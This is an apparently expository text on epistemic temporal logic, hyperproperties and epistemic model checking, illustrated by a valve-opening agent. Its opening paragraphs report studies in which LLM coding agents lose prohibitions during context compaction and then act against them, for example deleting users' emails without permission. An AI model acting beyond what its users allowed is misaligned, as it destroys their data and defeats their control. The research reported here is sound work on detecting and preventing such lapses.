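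Summaries keep more, but what they keep is hard to predict. Salle and colleagues gave coding agents a program to rebuild and three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out about two. Each summary draws on the one before, so a lost rule rarely reappears. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. Both models have since been superseded, and Salle and colleagues think newer models may write better summaries.

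Summaries also lose some kinds of instruction more often than others. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries lost 6 percent of the users' instructions about what to build, but 37 percent of those about what not to do or touch. A lost prohibition may also be harder to recover, because it may exist only in the context window, while a description of what to build tends to leave traces in files that the agent can read again. Overall, the summaries kept 81 percent of the instructions, compared with an average of 17 percent in Wang and colleagues' tests, which were harsher because they mostly used smaller models and placed a single instruction at the very start of a long history.

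When the summary made at compaction omits a prohibition, agents sometimes break it. Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to." It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found the same pattern across seven models, which broke a rule in 38 percent of cases when the summary had dropped it and in none when the summary kept it.

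The logic of knowledge does not represent this kind of failure well, because an agent in an interpreted system may forget evidence but never its program. A language-model agent often has its rules in the same context window as its evidence. If it forgets that the gauge showed "low" but remembers the rule that it may open the valve only when it knows the pipe is safe, it should hold back, but if it forgets the rule, it may open the valve.

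Wang and colleagues propose a remedy similar to the stored bit. A small model reads each message from the user, copies any standing instructions into a separate list, and attaches the list to every summary. The list retained over 90 percent of the instructions. But an agent may not follow an instruction even when it is in the context window. When they repeated the instruction after compaction in the email experiment, the agent still deleted emails without permission in 13 of 100 sessions.

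Saving everything to disk gives an agent perfect recall only in principle. Salle and colleagues tried writing the full history to a file before each compaction and telling the agent where to find it. The agents scored no better than they did with ordinary summaries. Until the agent opens the file, its local state contains the summary and the file's location, but not the history.

Stored notes can also go out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which new information invalidated an earlier memory, often only by implication. The models often accepted questions that assumed the outdated memory was still true. Better search does not fix this. *PACMI* (2026) points out that a stale memory may still be highly relevant to the question, so the search may still return it.

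Suppose the reader stores the note "The pressure is off" at step 1. In the original pipe system, this note works as well as perfect recall, because the pressure never comes back. If the plant may put the pipe back under pressure, the note can be false by step 2, so finding it in the context window does not give the agent knowledge. Neither does a summary that may contain mistakes or a reading from a gauge that can stick. The note "The gauge showed 'low' at step 1" is safer to store because it stays true whatever the plant does later. The agent can also use it to work out whether it needs to check the gauge again before acting, which a later section discusses.

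## Writing the rule, and when a rule about single runs is not enough

In epistemic temporal logic, the rule "Open the valve only if you know that the pressure is off" is G(open → K off). Other requirements on an agent's knowledge look similar but behave differently, and an engineer who writes the wrong one may get an agent that satisfies it by never opening the valve.

### Five formulas

| Formula | Requirement |
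|---|---|
| G(open → K off) | The agent opens the valve only when it knows that the pressure is off. |
| G(K off → F open) | Whenever the agent knows that the pressure is off, it opens the valve then or later. |
| F K off | At some step, the agent knows that the pressure is off. |
| G(f → F K P f) | If a fault f occurs, the agent eventually knows that one has occurred. |
| G ¬K P s | The observer never knows that the secret event s has occurred. |

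As before, P means "now or at some earlier time".

The first formula only forbids actions, so an agent that never opens a valve obeys it. The second requires action, but only from an agent that knows the pressure is off. In the pipe system, an agent with no gauge and no step counter never knows this, so it can obey both formulas by doing nothing. The third formula prevents this by requiring the agent to learn that the pressure is off. Whether it can learn this depends on the plant and on the agent's memory. In run H, for instance, the reader meets the requirement with synchronous perfect recall but not with asynchronous perfect recall.

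In the pipe example, *open* means that the agent opens the valve at this step, which makes the second formula too strong. An agent that remembers reading "low" continues to know that the pressure is off, so it would have to open the valve repeatedly. The engineer probably wants G(K off → (P open ∨ F open)), which a single opening satisfies. If *open* meant that the valve is in an open state, the first formula would be stricter, because the agent would have to close the valve as soon as it stopped knowing that the pressure was off. An agent with clock semantics could open the valve at step 1 of run L but would have to close it at step 2.

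The fault formula sets no deadline. Bollig describes a system in which every error eventually produces a visible signal, but any number of steps may pass first. The system satisfies the formula even though, for any given delay, some run exceeds it. To set a deadline of D steps, one can replace F with D copies of the operator X, where X φ means that φ holds at the next step.

The secrecy formula is weaker than it may sound. As Bollig points out, it allows the observer to know that the secret event has *not* occurred. It also allows the observer to be almost certain that the event has occurred, since one compatible run without it, however unlikely, makes K P s false.

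Secrecy also reverses the effect of a common modelling error, which is to include a run that could never happen. Under the first formula, the extra run can only make the agent more cautious, because the agent has one more possibility to rule out. Under the secrecy formula, the extra run may be the only one that hides the secret, so a system that leaks the secret can pass.

### Properties of runs and properties of systems

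A *trace property* is a requirement that can be judged on each run separately. A system has the property if all its runs do. "Open the valve only if the pressure is off" is a trace property, so an inspector can check it one log at a time. A *hyperproperty* is a requirement on the whole set of runs, and it may compare runs. According to *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025), Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider coined the term in 2008, though computer security researchers had worked with such requirements since the early 1980s.

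The knowledge rule is not, in general, a trace property. The guesser whose valve has an interlock that jams it under pressure is a counterexample. In a system containing only run L, the pressure is always off, so the guesser knows this and obeys the rule. In a system containing only run H, the guesser tries the valve at step 1, but the valve jams and never opens, so the rule isn't broken. In the system containing both runs, the guesser breaks the rule by opening the valve at (L, 1) without knowing that the pressure is off. A test of single runs that accepts L and H separately must also accept the system containing both, so no such test can be equivalent to the rule.

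By Moses's theorem, the plain rule is enough if the agent's observations determine when it opens the valve. Comparing runs matters when something else affects the action, such as an interlock or a coin toss, or when an inspector has only some of the runs.

### Comparing two runs

Ordinary linear temporal logic cannot make the comparison, since each of its formulas describes a single trace. Adding quantifiers over propositions does not change this, as *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (2025) explains. The logic CTL* does have quantifiers over a system's possible paths, but a second quantifier replaces the first path instead of adding to it, so a formula never has two paths in hand at once. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, therefore introduced *HyperLTL*, in which each quantifier names a run and each proposition carries the name of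 the run it describes. In HyperLTL, the knowledge rule becomes:

∀x ∀y. (open_x → off_y) W (obs_x ≠ obs_y)

Here W is "weak until", which means that the condition on its left must hold until the one on its right becomes true, or forever if that never happens. In words, for any two runs x and y, as long as the agent's observations in both have been the same so far, the agent may open the valve in x only at a step when the pressure is off in y.

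An agent in run x cannot rule out that it is in run y as long as its observations in the two runs have matched so far. The formula therefore states the truth condition for K under synchronous perfect recall. It also includes the plain rule, since x and y may be the same run. The formula can refer only to what the traces record, so the traces must include the agent's observations at each step as well as the state of the pipe.

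The formula takes its form from computer security, where Finkbeiner, Rabe and Sánchez (2013) used it to express *noninterference*, the requirement that secret inputs do not affect what an outsider sees. Any two runs must produce the same outputs until their public inputs differ.

The table below applies the plain rule and the two-run rule to five agents. The coin-tosser is the earlier agent that has no gauge and sometimes opens the valve at random. The first column refers to a run in which it opens the valve.

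| Agent | Plain rule, safe pipe only | Plain rule, all runs | Two-run rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | obeys | obeys | obeys |
| Agent that waits until step 3 | obeys | obeys | obeys |
| Guesser | obeys | breaks | breaks |
| Coin-tosser | obeys | breaks | breaks |
| Guesser with an interlock | obeys | obeys | breaks |

The reader agent can tell runs L and H apart at step 1, before it opens the valve, so the formula places no further requirement on that pair. The agent that waits opens the valve when the pressure is off in both runs. The other three agents fail on the same comparison because they open the valve at step 1 on a safe pipe, having observed nothing that would have been different on a pipe under pressure.

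An inspector can sometimes use this comparison to catch an agent before it causes an accident. Suppose one log shows the coin-tosser opening the valve on a safe pipe, and another shows it leaving the valve shut on a pipe under pressure after the same observations. Neither log contains a breach of the plain rule, but from the two together the inspector can prove that the agent opened the first valve without knowing that the pressure was off. Logs alone cannot prove that an agent obeys the two-run rule, however, unless they cover every possible run.

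To test whether the agent knew *before* it acted, the engineer also has to limit the observations at each step to what the agent had available when it chose its action. Suppose the traces instead list the valve's position among the guesser's observations at the same step as the opening. With the interlock, the valve opens at step 1 in run L and stays shut in run H, so the observations differ at step 1 and the guesser passes, even though it learned that the pressure was off only from the valve's opening.

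The formula can be adapted to an agent with less memory. For clock semantics, the engineer compares only the current observations:

∀x ∀y. G(obs_x = obs_y → (open_x → off_y))

The reader with clock semantics passes if it opens the valve at step 1 but fails if it waits until step 2 of run L, when it no longer has the reading.

For systems with finitely many states where every path through them is a possible run, HyperLTL can express two more of the five requirements. A fault is always detected if, whenever two runs look the same to the agent forever and one contains a fault, the other does too. A secret stays hidden if, for every run, there *exists* a run that looks the same to the observer forever and in which the secret event never occurs. *Noninference*, a security policy that Clarkson and colleagues write in HyperLTL, has a similar form: for every run, there must be another that looks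 the same to an ordinary user but has a dummy value in place of every secret input.

Unlike detection, secrecy involves a switch from "for every" to "there exists". One pair of runs can show that a fault goes undetected, but showing that a secret leaks requires proving that no suitable second run exists. *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2022) uses this difference to classify requirements on observers. Requirements with more such switches are generally harder to check, and a later section covers the computational complexity.

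### One step for every run

HyperLTL cannot express F K off, although the formula looks no more complicated than the others. An agent with a step counter and no gauge shows why. At any given step, its local state is the same in every run, so it knows that the pressure is off only if the pressure is off in all runs at that step. For this agent, F K off therefore requires a single step at which the pressure is off in every run. In the pipe system, step 3 is such a step.

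The HyperLTL formula ∀y. F off_y is too weak, because it means "in every run, the pressure is off at some step" and lets that step differ between runs. Suppose we change the plant so that every pipe starts under pressure, and the plant vents some pipes at step 3 and the rest at step 4, each for one step only. Each pipe is safe at some step, but they are never all safe at the same step. At step 4 the agent knows that the pressure is off or was off one step earlier, but it never knows that the pressure is off now.

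*HyperCTL\** extends HyperLTL by allowing quantifiers after temporal operators, so one can write "at some step, for every run y, the pressure is off in y". But a quantifier in that position covers only runs that have passed through the same states as the current run so far. It leaves out runs that have passed through different states but looked the same to the agent, and what the agent knows depends on those runs too.

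*Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics* (Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat, 2014) proves that no other formula works either. Its example is XFK¬p, for an agent that observes nothing but knows the time. This formula requires that there is a step after the first at which p is false in every run. If p means that the pipe is under pressure, this is F K off with the first step left out. The X is there because all runs of the paper's systems start in the same state, which would otherwise make the formula too easy to satisfy.

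For each number n, the construction uses two systems with n + 1 runs each. In the first system, at every step after the start, at least one run has p, so XFK¬p is false. Over a long stretch, exactly one run has p at each step, and which run it is keeps changing. The second system is the same except that, at one step in this stretch, p is deleted from the only run that has it. No run has p at that step, so XFK¬p is true.

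A HyperCTL* formula of length less than n cannot name all the runs at once. None of the runs it names has p at the altered step, but the same is true at many ordinary steps, where the run that has p is not among those named. Bozzelli and colleagues arrange the occurrences of p in a nested, repeating pattern so that the formula cannot pick out the altered step by its position either. The formula therefore has the same truth value in both systems. This works for every n, so no HyperCTL* formula is equivalent to XFK¬p. K covers all the runs that look the same to the agent, however many there are, while a HyperCTL* formula can compare only a fixed number at a time.

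HyperCTL* also cannot express the requirement to act once safety is known, G(K off → F open). An agent that never opens a valve obeys this requirement exactly when it never knows that the pressure is off. So if HyperCTL* could express the requirement, it could also express that the agent knows at some step that the pressure is off, which it cannot. Comparing two runs at a time is enough for the rule that forbids acting without knowledge, but not for a rule that requires the agent to gain knowledge or to act on it.

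Bozzelli and colleagues also found a HyperLTL formula that the epistemic temporal logic KLTL cannot express, even with CTL*'s path quantifiers added. The formula requires two runs x and y such that p holds in x up to and including some step, p is false in y at that step, and p has the same value in both runs at every later step. If p means that the pipe is under pressure, runs H and L are such a pair, because p differs between them at step 2 and is the same from step 3 on. Once K has moved the evaluation from one run to another, the rest of a KLTL formula can no longer refer to the first run, so it cannot compare how the two continue. Each logic can express something that the other cannot, so logicians call them *incomparable*.

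### Logics that can express both

These results are correct, and so are two earlier theorems that seem to contradict them. Finkbeiner and colleagues proved in 2013 that HyperCTL, an early version of HyperCTL*, can express every formula of epistemic temporal logic with synchronous perfect recall, and Clarkson and colleagues proved the same for HyperLTL a year later. There is no contradiction because, as Bozzelli and colleagues point out, the earlier proofs use a wider kind of quantification, in which a quantifier can choose a run together with extra propositions that are not part of the system and may be true or false at any step.

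An extra proposition can serve as a marker for a step. Let *mark* be true at exactly one step of run m. For the agent with a step counter and no gauge, F K off then becomes:

∃m ∀y. F(mark_m ∧ off_y)

The formula selects the step first and then checks every run at that step. In the general translation, one marker shows the steps at which the agent must know the fact, and another shows how far back from those steps the observations must match. An engineer can get the same effect with the narrower quantifiers by adding to the model an independent component that switches the marker on and off arbitrarily. Another logic, HyperQPTL, makes the extra quantifiers explicit, with separate quantifiers for runs and for propositions. Finkbeiner's survey lists it as covering all of epistemic temporal logic.

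Bozzelli and colleagues instead added operators for the past to HyperCTL*, along with a quantifier that covers every run of the system at the current step, whatever states that run has passed through. K φ, evaluated on run x, then becomes "for every run y, if the agent's observations in x and y have matched at every step up to now, φ holds in y now". Two run variables are enough to translate any formula with K, however deeply it nests one agent's knowledge inside another's.

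The same logic can express *distributed knowledge*, which is what a group of agents would know if they pooled their observations. Suppose one agent can see the needle of a gauge and another can see which of two scales the gauge is using. Neither may know that the pressure is abnormal, though together they have enough information to tell. Combinations of the operators K_A and K_B cannot express distributed knowledge in general, but the extended logic does so by requiring the runs to match on both agents' observations.

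*Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) translates KLTL into a first-order logic called FO[<,E], whose variables stand for points. The relation < orders the points of one run in time, and E relates any two points that have the same time, whether or not they are in the same run. The definition of knowledge carries over almost word for word, with E used to pick out the points that have the same time. For the agent with only a step counter, F K off becomes ∃a ∀b (E(a, b) → off(b)), which means that there is a point such that the pressure is off at every point with the same time. FO[<,E] can also express everything in HyperLTL, including the formula that KLTL cannot, so it is strictly more expressive than KLTL.

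### Knowing why

Finkbeiner and Siber's translation also covers statements about what would have happened if something had been different. They use such statements to define when a system is explainable to an agent. In their example, an applicant applies for one of several jobs, and a recruiter makes an offer only if the application matches the recruiter's preferences. Their main requirement is that whenever the applicant gets no offer, there is a particular other application that the applicant *knows* could have led to one.

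Suppose a woman applies for a job in IT, but the recruiter wants a woman for sales. If the applicant can see the recruiter's preferences after the decision, she knows that applying for sales would have worked. If the preferences stay hidden, her experience also fits a run in which the recruiter wanted someone for accounting, where applying for sales would have failed. She then knows she should have done something differently, but not what. Moore made the same distinction between knowing that some combination opens a safe and knowing which one does.

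An ordinary "if … then" inside K would not capture this. The applicant knows that she did not apply for sales, so "if I applied for sales, I got an offer" is trivially true in every run that fits her observations. Finkbeiner and Siber instead follow the philosopher David Lewis and consider the runs in which she did apply for sales that are most similar to the actual run. The modeller decides what makes two runs similar, and may decide differently for different agents. For the applicant, the modeller might exclude runs in which her gender is different, because she could not act on such an explanation. This exclusion makes the requirement harder to meet. If the recruiter turns her down only because he wanted a man, no alternative within her control would have led to an offer, even if she can see exactly what he wanted.

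## Checking a system against the rule, and what it costs

Epistemic model checking uses a computer to determine whether a formula of epistemic temporal logic is true at the start of every run of a system, given a finite model of that system. The model checker works on a *state graph*, a finite list of states with the possible steps between them. It cannot try the runs one by one, because they never end and there may be infinitely many of them.

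Seven states are enough to model the pipe. L0, L1 and L2 are the first three states of run L, and H0, H1 and H2 are the first three of run H. Both runs reach V, the vented pipe, at step 3 and stay there. The pressure is on in H0, H1 and H2 and off in the other four states. The gauge shows "low" in L1 and "high" in H1, and is blank elsewhere. The modeller also marks the states in which the agent opens the valve, which are L1 for the reader and both L1 and H1 for the guesser.

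### Agents with little memory

Under the observational semantics, an agent's knowledge depends only on its current observation, so the checker can treat it as a label on states. To find where K(off) is true, it groups the reachable states by observation and labels a whole group if the pressure is off in every member. L1 is alone in the "low" group and gets the label. The blank group (L0, L2, H0, H2 and V) does not, because the pressure is on in H0 and H2. The rule G(open → K off) then holds exactly when every reachable state labelled "open" is also labelled "K(off)", which is true for the reader.

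For longer formulas, the checker starts with the innermost K and works outwards, replacing each part with a new label once it has been checked. If the formula inside K is about the future, as in K(F off), the checker first finds the states from which every path satisfies that formula. The checker ignores unreachable states. For example, if the model includes a state in which the gauge shows "low" while the pressure is on, but no run reaches it, that state should not stop the agent from knowing that the pressure is off.

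For clock semantics, *The Complexity of Epistemic Model Checking* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2010) pairs each state with the set of all states the system could be in at that step. For the pipe, these sets are {L0, H0}, {L1, H1}, {L2, H2} and then {V}. To evaluate K at a state, the checker looks only at the members of the paired set where the agent makes the same observation. In L2 the agent does not know that the pressure is off, because H2 is in the same set and the gauge is blank there too. In V it does know, because V is the only state in the set. The sets do not depend on what anyone observes, so the same sequence works for every agent.

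### Agents with perfect recall

With synchronous perfect recall, each agent needs its own possible-state set. Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano (2024), in *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time*, update these sets by the method described earlier. For the pipe, the sets are:

| Step | Agent that reads "low" | Agent that reads "high" | Agent with no gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {L0, H0} | {L0, H0} | {L0, H0} |
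| 1 | {L1} | {H1} | {L1, H1} |
| 2 | {L2} | {H2} | {L2, H2} |
| 3 and after | {V} | {V} | {V} |

In terms of pressure alone, "low" leads to {off} from step 1 onward. "High" leads to {on} at steps 1 and 2 and {off} at step 3.

The checker then uses the *subset construction* to build a new state graph, in which each state pairs the actual state with the agent's possible-state set. Each pair contains everything needed to evaluate K, so the labelling method for agents without memory works on the new graph. The reader opens the valve in the pair (L1, {L1}), where it knows that the pressure is off, but the guesser opens it in (L1, {L1, H1}), where it doesn't know this. The checker can therefore return run L as a counterexample for the guesser, even though the pipe in that run is safe.

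Bollig proves by induction on the number of observations that the set contains exactly the states the system could have reached, given those observations. Some models have a fairness condition, which rules out certain infinite paths, such as one in which the plant delays venting forever. For the proof to hold in these models, the checker must first delete every state from which no permitted path continues. Otherwise, the set could contain a state that no run passes through, and the agent would seem to know less than it does.

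Asynchronous perfect recall needs a different update. The set stays the same until the observation changes. The new set then also includes every state the system can reach without another visible change. After "high", the display goes blank and the set becomes {H2, V}. The set never changes again, so this agent never learns of the venting.

A system with n states has 2ⁿ possible sets and therefore up to n × 2ⁿ pairs. For the pipe the limit is 7 × 128 = 896, although the reader's graph has only seven reachable pairs. A checker can save memory by following one path at a time instead of building the whole graph. It then stores only the current pair, whose set takes one bit per state, and a little bookkeeping. Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano show that if any path breaks the rule, one that ends in a repeating loop also breaks it, and they give an exponential limit on the lengths of the loop and the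 path leading to it. Counting up to that limit takes only a polynomial number of bits, though the search may still take exponential time.

### What one agent knows about another

Suppose a second agent, B, has a step counter but no gauge, and we want to check whether B knows at step 2 that the reader, A, knows *whether* the pressure is off. B's possible-state set, {L2, H2}, isn't enough to determine this, because it would be the same if A had never looked at the gauge.

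For each state B considers possible, the checker has to store the set of states A would consider possible. If A reads the gauge, the checker stores the pairs (L2, {L2}) and (H2, {H2}). In both, A knows whether the pressure is off, so B knows that A knows. If A has no gauge, the pairs are (L2, {L2, H2}) and (H2, {L2, H2}), and in neither does A know whether the pressure is off.

The checker therefore applies the subset construction for A, then applies it again to the resulting graph for B. The maximum number of sets rises from 2⁷ = 128 to 2⁸⁹⁶, a number with 270 digits. A formula about what A knows about B's knowledge of A needs a third round, which can increase the maximum exponentially again.

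The *alternation depth* of a formula counts these rounds. It is the largest number of knowledge operators in a nested chain, counting consecutive operators for the same agent once. The formula K_A ¬K_A φ has depth one, because A knows the same things at all the points it cannot tell apart. "A knows or B knows" also has depth one, since neither operator is inside the other. K_B K_A φ has depth two.

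### What an agent knows about the past

Tracking facts about the past requires a record alongside each state in the agent's possible-state set. At step 3, for example, the set is {V} whether the agent read "low" or "high". With a record of whether the pressure has ever been on, the set is {(V, no)} after "low" and {(V, yes)} after "high".

This record takes one bit. For longer formulas about the past, the number of possible records can grow exponentially with the formula's length, and storing a set of them may take exponential memory. Bollig and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in general, even with one agent and a single K.

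Their proof encodes a tiling puzzle, in which neighbouring tiles must have matching colours on a grid 2^m cells wide. The system outputs the grid one cell at a time, row by row. A short formula can easily compare tiles that are side by side, but a tile and the one above it are 2^m cells apart. The system therefore has two hidden tags, which it may attach to any two cells. The agent sees the tiles but not the tags, so at the end it cannot rule out any placement of them. The formula states that the agent knows that if the tags are on two cells, one directly above the other, the colours match. A single K thus covers every vertical pair, and the operators for the past refer back to the tagged cells. Other researchers had already shown that the puzzle can require exponential memory, so the checking problem can too.

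### The complexity results

Researchers measure the difficulty of model checking by the time or memory it needs as the input grows.

- *PTIME*: the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.
- *PSPACE*: the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.
- *PH*, the polynomial hierarchy: questions such as "for every x, is there a y such that …?", with a fixed number of switches between "every" and "there is" and a final condition that is quick to check. PH lies between PTIME and PSPACE.
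- *EXPSPACE*: the memory grows at most exponentially. In *k-EXPSPACE*, the limit is a tower of k exponentials, so 0-EXPSPACE is PSPACE.
- *Non-elementary*: no tower of fixed height is enough.
- *Undecidable*: no algorithm gives the right answer for every input.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

Van der Meyden and Shilov obtained the first results for agents with perfect recall, as Engelhardt, Gammie and van der Meyden recount in *Model Checking Knowledge and Linear Time*. With two or more agents, checking KLTL is decidable but non-elementary, and adding an operator for common knowledge makes it undecidable. The subset construction must be repeated for each change of agent, and common knowledge involves infinitely many such changes. Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano later found the exact complexity for each alternation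 depth, which had been an open question for 20 years.

The table lists the main results. CTL is a branching-time logic in which every temporal operator comes with "on every path" or "on some path". The input is a state graph except in the second row, where it is a program of several components running together.

| Memory | Formulas | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | CTL with knowledge and common knowledge | PTIME-complete | Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano |
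| Observational, program as input | CTL with knowledge | PSPACE-complete | Lomuscio and Raimondi, discussed below |
| Observational or clock | KLTL with common knowledge | PSPACE-complete | Engelhardt and colleagues |
| Clock | CTL with knowledge and common knowledge | At least as hard as every level of PH, at most PSPACE | Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano |
| Synchronous perfect recall, one agent | KLTL | PSPACE-complete | Engelhardt and colleagues |
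| Synchronous perfect recall, broadcast only | KLTL with common knowledge | PSPACE-complete | Engelhardt and colleagues |
| Perfect recall, either kind | KLTL, alternation depth one | PSPACE-complete | Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano |
| Perfect recall, either kind | KLTL, alternation depth at most k | (k − 1)-EXPSPACE-complete | Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano |
| Synchronous perfect recall | KLTL, any nesting | Non-elementary | Engelhardt and colleagues |
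| Synchronous perfect recall | KLTL with common knowledge | Undecidable | Engelhardt and colleagues |
| Synchronous perfect recall | Past and future, with deadlines, alternation depth one | EXPSPACE-complete | Bollig and colleagues |

The modeller can handle bounded recall by putting the remembered observations into the states and using the method for agents without memory, so bounded recall does not need its own row. The new graph can grow exponentially with the number of steps remembered.

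In the last row, each deadline applies to the first time something happens, or to the most recent time if the deadline concerns the past. Bollig and colleagues conjecture that the more usual kind of deadline, which any occurrence within the time limit can satisfy, would raise the complexity to 2-EXPSPACE.

The entry for CTL with clock semantics corrects an earlier claim. Huang and van der Meyden had announced that this problem was PSPACE-complete. Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano repeated the result in a conference paper, but later found that the proof shows only that the problem is at least as hard as every level of the polynomial hierarchy (PH). Van der Meyden confirmed this. The exact complexity is still unknown.

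In several rows, adding K does not raise the overall complexity, because linear temporal logic without K is already PSPACE-complete. In practice, though, formulas are short and models can be huge, so the growth in checking time with model size matters most. For a fixed formula without K, the time grows only in proportion to the model's size. Engelhardt and colleagues show that with K and perfect recall, some fixed formulas are PSPACE-hard to check as the model grows, even with one agent.

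### A cheaper check for the basic rule

The rule G(open → K off) is much easier to check than these results suggest. To show that the agent does not know the pressure is off, the checker needs only one other run that has looked the same to the agent so far but has the pressure on. It can therefore follow two copies of the system side by side, as in the two-run formula of the previous section. It starts with every pair of initial states, moves both copies forward one step at a time, and drops a pair as soon as the agent's observations differ. The agent breaks the rule if, in some remaining pair, it opens the valve in the first copy while the pressure is on in the second.

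For the reader, the checker drops the pair (L1, H1) because the gauge shows "low" in one state and "high" in the other. The guesser sees neither reading, so the pair remains and the rule fails. The pipe has at most 7 × 7 = 49 pairs, and a system with n states has at most n² pairs, compared with 2ⁿ possible-state sets.

This shortcut does not work for secrecy, because a single pair of runs cannot show that a secret leaks. Cohen and Lomuscio, in *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*, find a similar divide for formulas about knowledge and past time. Checking time grows polynomially with the size of the system for what they call positive specifications and at most exponentially for negative ones, however deeply the knowledge operators are nested.

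Bozzelli and colleagues show that model checking for their extension of HyperCTL* is decidable but non-elementary, and that its exact complexity depends on how many times the formula switches between "for every run" and "there exists a run".

### Tools

MCMAS and MCK are two of the main epistemic model checkers. Engelhardt and colleagues write that MCMAS uses observational semantics and CTL, while MCK also supports clock semantics and perfect recall, with both linear and branching time. Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano add that MCK handles both synchronous and asynchronous perfect recall. A third tool, DEMO, uses a logic of information updates that in effect assumes perfect recall. When Engelhardt and colleagues wrote, all the tools that offered perfect recall severely restricted how formulas could combine knowledge with time, because of the computation required.

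An engineer could check the pipe rule with MCMAS if the agent acts on its current reading. If the agent reads the gauge at step 1 and opens the valve at step 2, the engineer needs either MCK with perfect recall or an MCMAS model that includes the stored reading in what the agent observes.

Engineers usually describe the components of a system in a modelling language instead of writing out its state graph by hand. The number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the description. Thirty valves that can each be open or shut have more than a billion combinations. Lomuscio and Raimondi, in *The complexity of model checking concurrent programs against CTLK specifications*, analyse this kind of input and apply their results to MCMAS and another checker, Verics. Model checking CTLK specifications takes polynomial time on a state graph but is PSPACE-complete when the input is a program.

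To avoid listing every state, many tools use *binary decision diagrams*, which represent a set of states as a network of yes-or-no tests on variables. A set with a regular structure may have a small diagram even if it contains billions of states, but other sets have diagrams too large to store. Huang and van der Meyden give algorithms that use these diagrams for observational and clock semantics and for both kinds of perfect recall.

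### When an unsafe agent passes

A model checker tests a model, which may differ from the real system. For instance, if the modeller leaves out the runs in which the gauge sticks on "low", the agent reading the gauge passes the check, even though in the real plant it could open a valve under pressure.

The modeller can include every run and still be wrong about what the agent observes. Suppose two pipes are side by side and the reader's camera points at the wrong gauge. If the modeller assumes that the reader sees the gauge on its own pipe, the reader passes the check, but in the plant it opens its valve whenever the other pipe is safe, even if its own is pressurised.

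Contradictory assumptions are harder to notice. If no run satisfies all of a model's fairness conditions, the system has no runs, so every rule about all runs is trivially true and even the guesser passes. An engineer can guard against this by also testing agents that should fail, such as the guesser. If one of them passes, there is an error in the model, the formula or the tool.

Some tools look for counterexamples only up to a fixed number of steps, a method known as bounded model checking. If the plant puts the pipe back under pressure at step 50 and the agent opens the valve then, a search that stops at step 20 will miss it. The method itself may also contain a mistake. Huang and van der Meyden argue that some earlier work on bounded model checking with clock semantics was incorrect.

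A failed check can also be misleading. Bollig points out that when modellers don't know how something behaves, they often allow several possibilities, some of which may never occur in the real system. The reader could then fail the check because of a kind of gauge fault that cannot happen.

Finally, the model must correctly describe when the agent acts. L1 is labelled "open" because the reader's program opens the valve after "low". If the real program also opens the valve after a timeout, the checker has tested a different agent from the one that runs.

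## Programs whose conditions are tests of knowledge

Model checking tells an engineer whether a finished agent obeys the rule. A *knowledge-based program* helps with the earlier job of building one. It looks like an ordinary program, except that its conditions test what the agent knows. For the maintenance agent, the program is:

if K(off) then open, else wait

At every step, the program requires the agent to open the valve if it knows that the pressure is off, and to leave it shut otherwise. The rule G(open → K off) is weaker, because an agent can satisfy it by leaving every valve shut, even when it knows that the pressure is off.

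No computer can run the program directly. A processor can test whether the gauge shows "low", but whether K(off) is true depends on all the runs that could have occurred, and these may depend on what the agent does. Someone first has to find an ordinary program that behaves as the knowledge-based one requires. Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi defined when an ordinary program meets this requirement.

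### From program to protocol

A *protocol* assigns an action to each of the agent's local states, without mentioning knowledge. To find out whether a protocol *implements* the program:

1. Run the protocol in the plant and collect all the runs it can produce.
2. Find the local states in which K(off) is true, given this set of runs.
3. Write down the action that the program requires in each local state: "open" where K(off) is true and "wait" everywhere else. The result is again a protocol.
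4. Compare it with the original protocol. If they are the same, the protocol implements the program.

The runs and the agent's knowledge determine each other, but the definition is not circular, because the test starts from a complete protocol and only checks it. An implementation is a *fixed point* of steps 1 to 3, meaning that they turn it into itself.

Suppose an agent has a step counter but no gauge. The guesser's protocol opens the valve at step 1. In the resulting runs, L and H, the agent does not know at step 1 that the pressure is off, so the program requires it to wait, and the protocol fails the test. Under the protocol "wait until step 3, then open at every step", K(off) is false at steps 0 to 2 and true from step 3 on, so the program prescribes exactly this protocol.

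K(off) is trivially true in any local state that no run reaches, because no point of the system can make it false there. For example, the gauge never shows "high" at step 2, so the program, read strictly, requires an agent with a clock to open the valve if it sees "high" at that step. In *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, Halpern and Moses use a looser notion, *de facto implementation*, which compares the two protocols only in local states that occur. An engineer can then choose "wait" for all the others.

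### The pipe with three kinds of memory

Opening the valve changes neither the pressure nor the gauge, so step 2 of the test gives the same answers for every protocol. The program therefore has exactly one implementation for each kind of memory, apart from differences in local states that never occur.

| Memory | Implementation | Opens in run L | Opens in run H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | Open if the gauge shows "low" | At step 1 | Never |
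| Clock | Open if the gauge shows "low" or the time is 3 or later | At step 1 and from step 3 | From step 3 |
| Synchronous perfect recall | Open if the gauge has ever shown "low" or the time is 3 or later | From step 1 | From step 3 |

If the plant vents the pipe at step 4 instead, the knowledge-based program stays the same, and only the number in the last two implementations changes. If the gauge can stick on "low", the condition about "low" disappears from all three implementations. The observational agent then never opens the valve, and the other two wait until the plant vents the pipe. An engineer who had written "if the gauge shows 'low' then open" would have had to notice the problem and rewrite the program.

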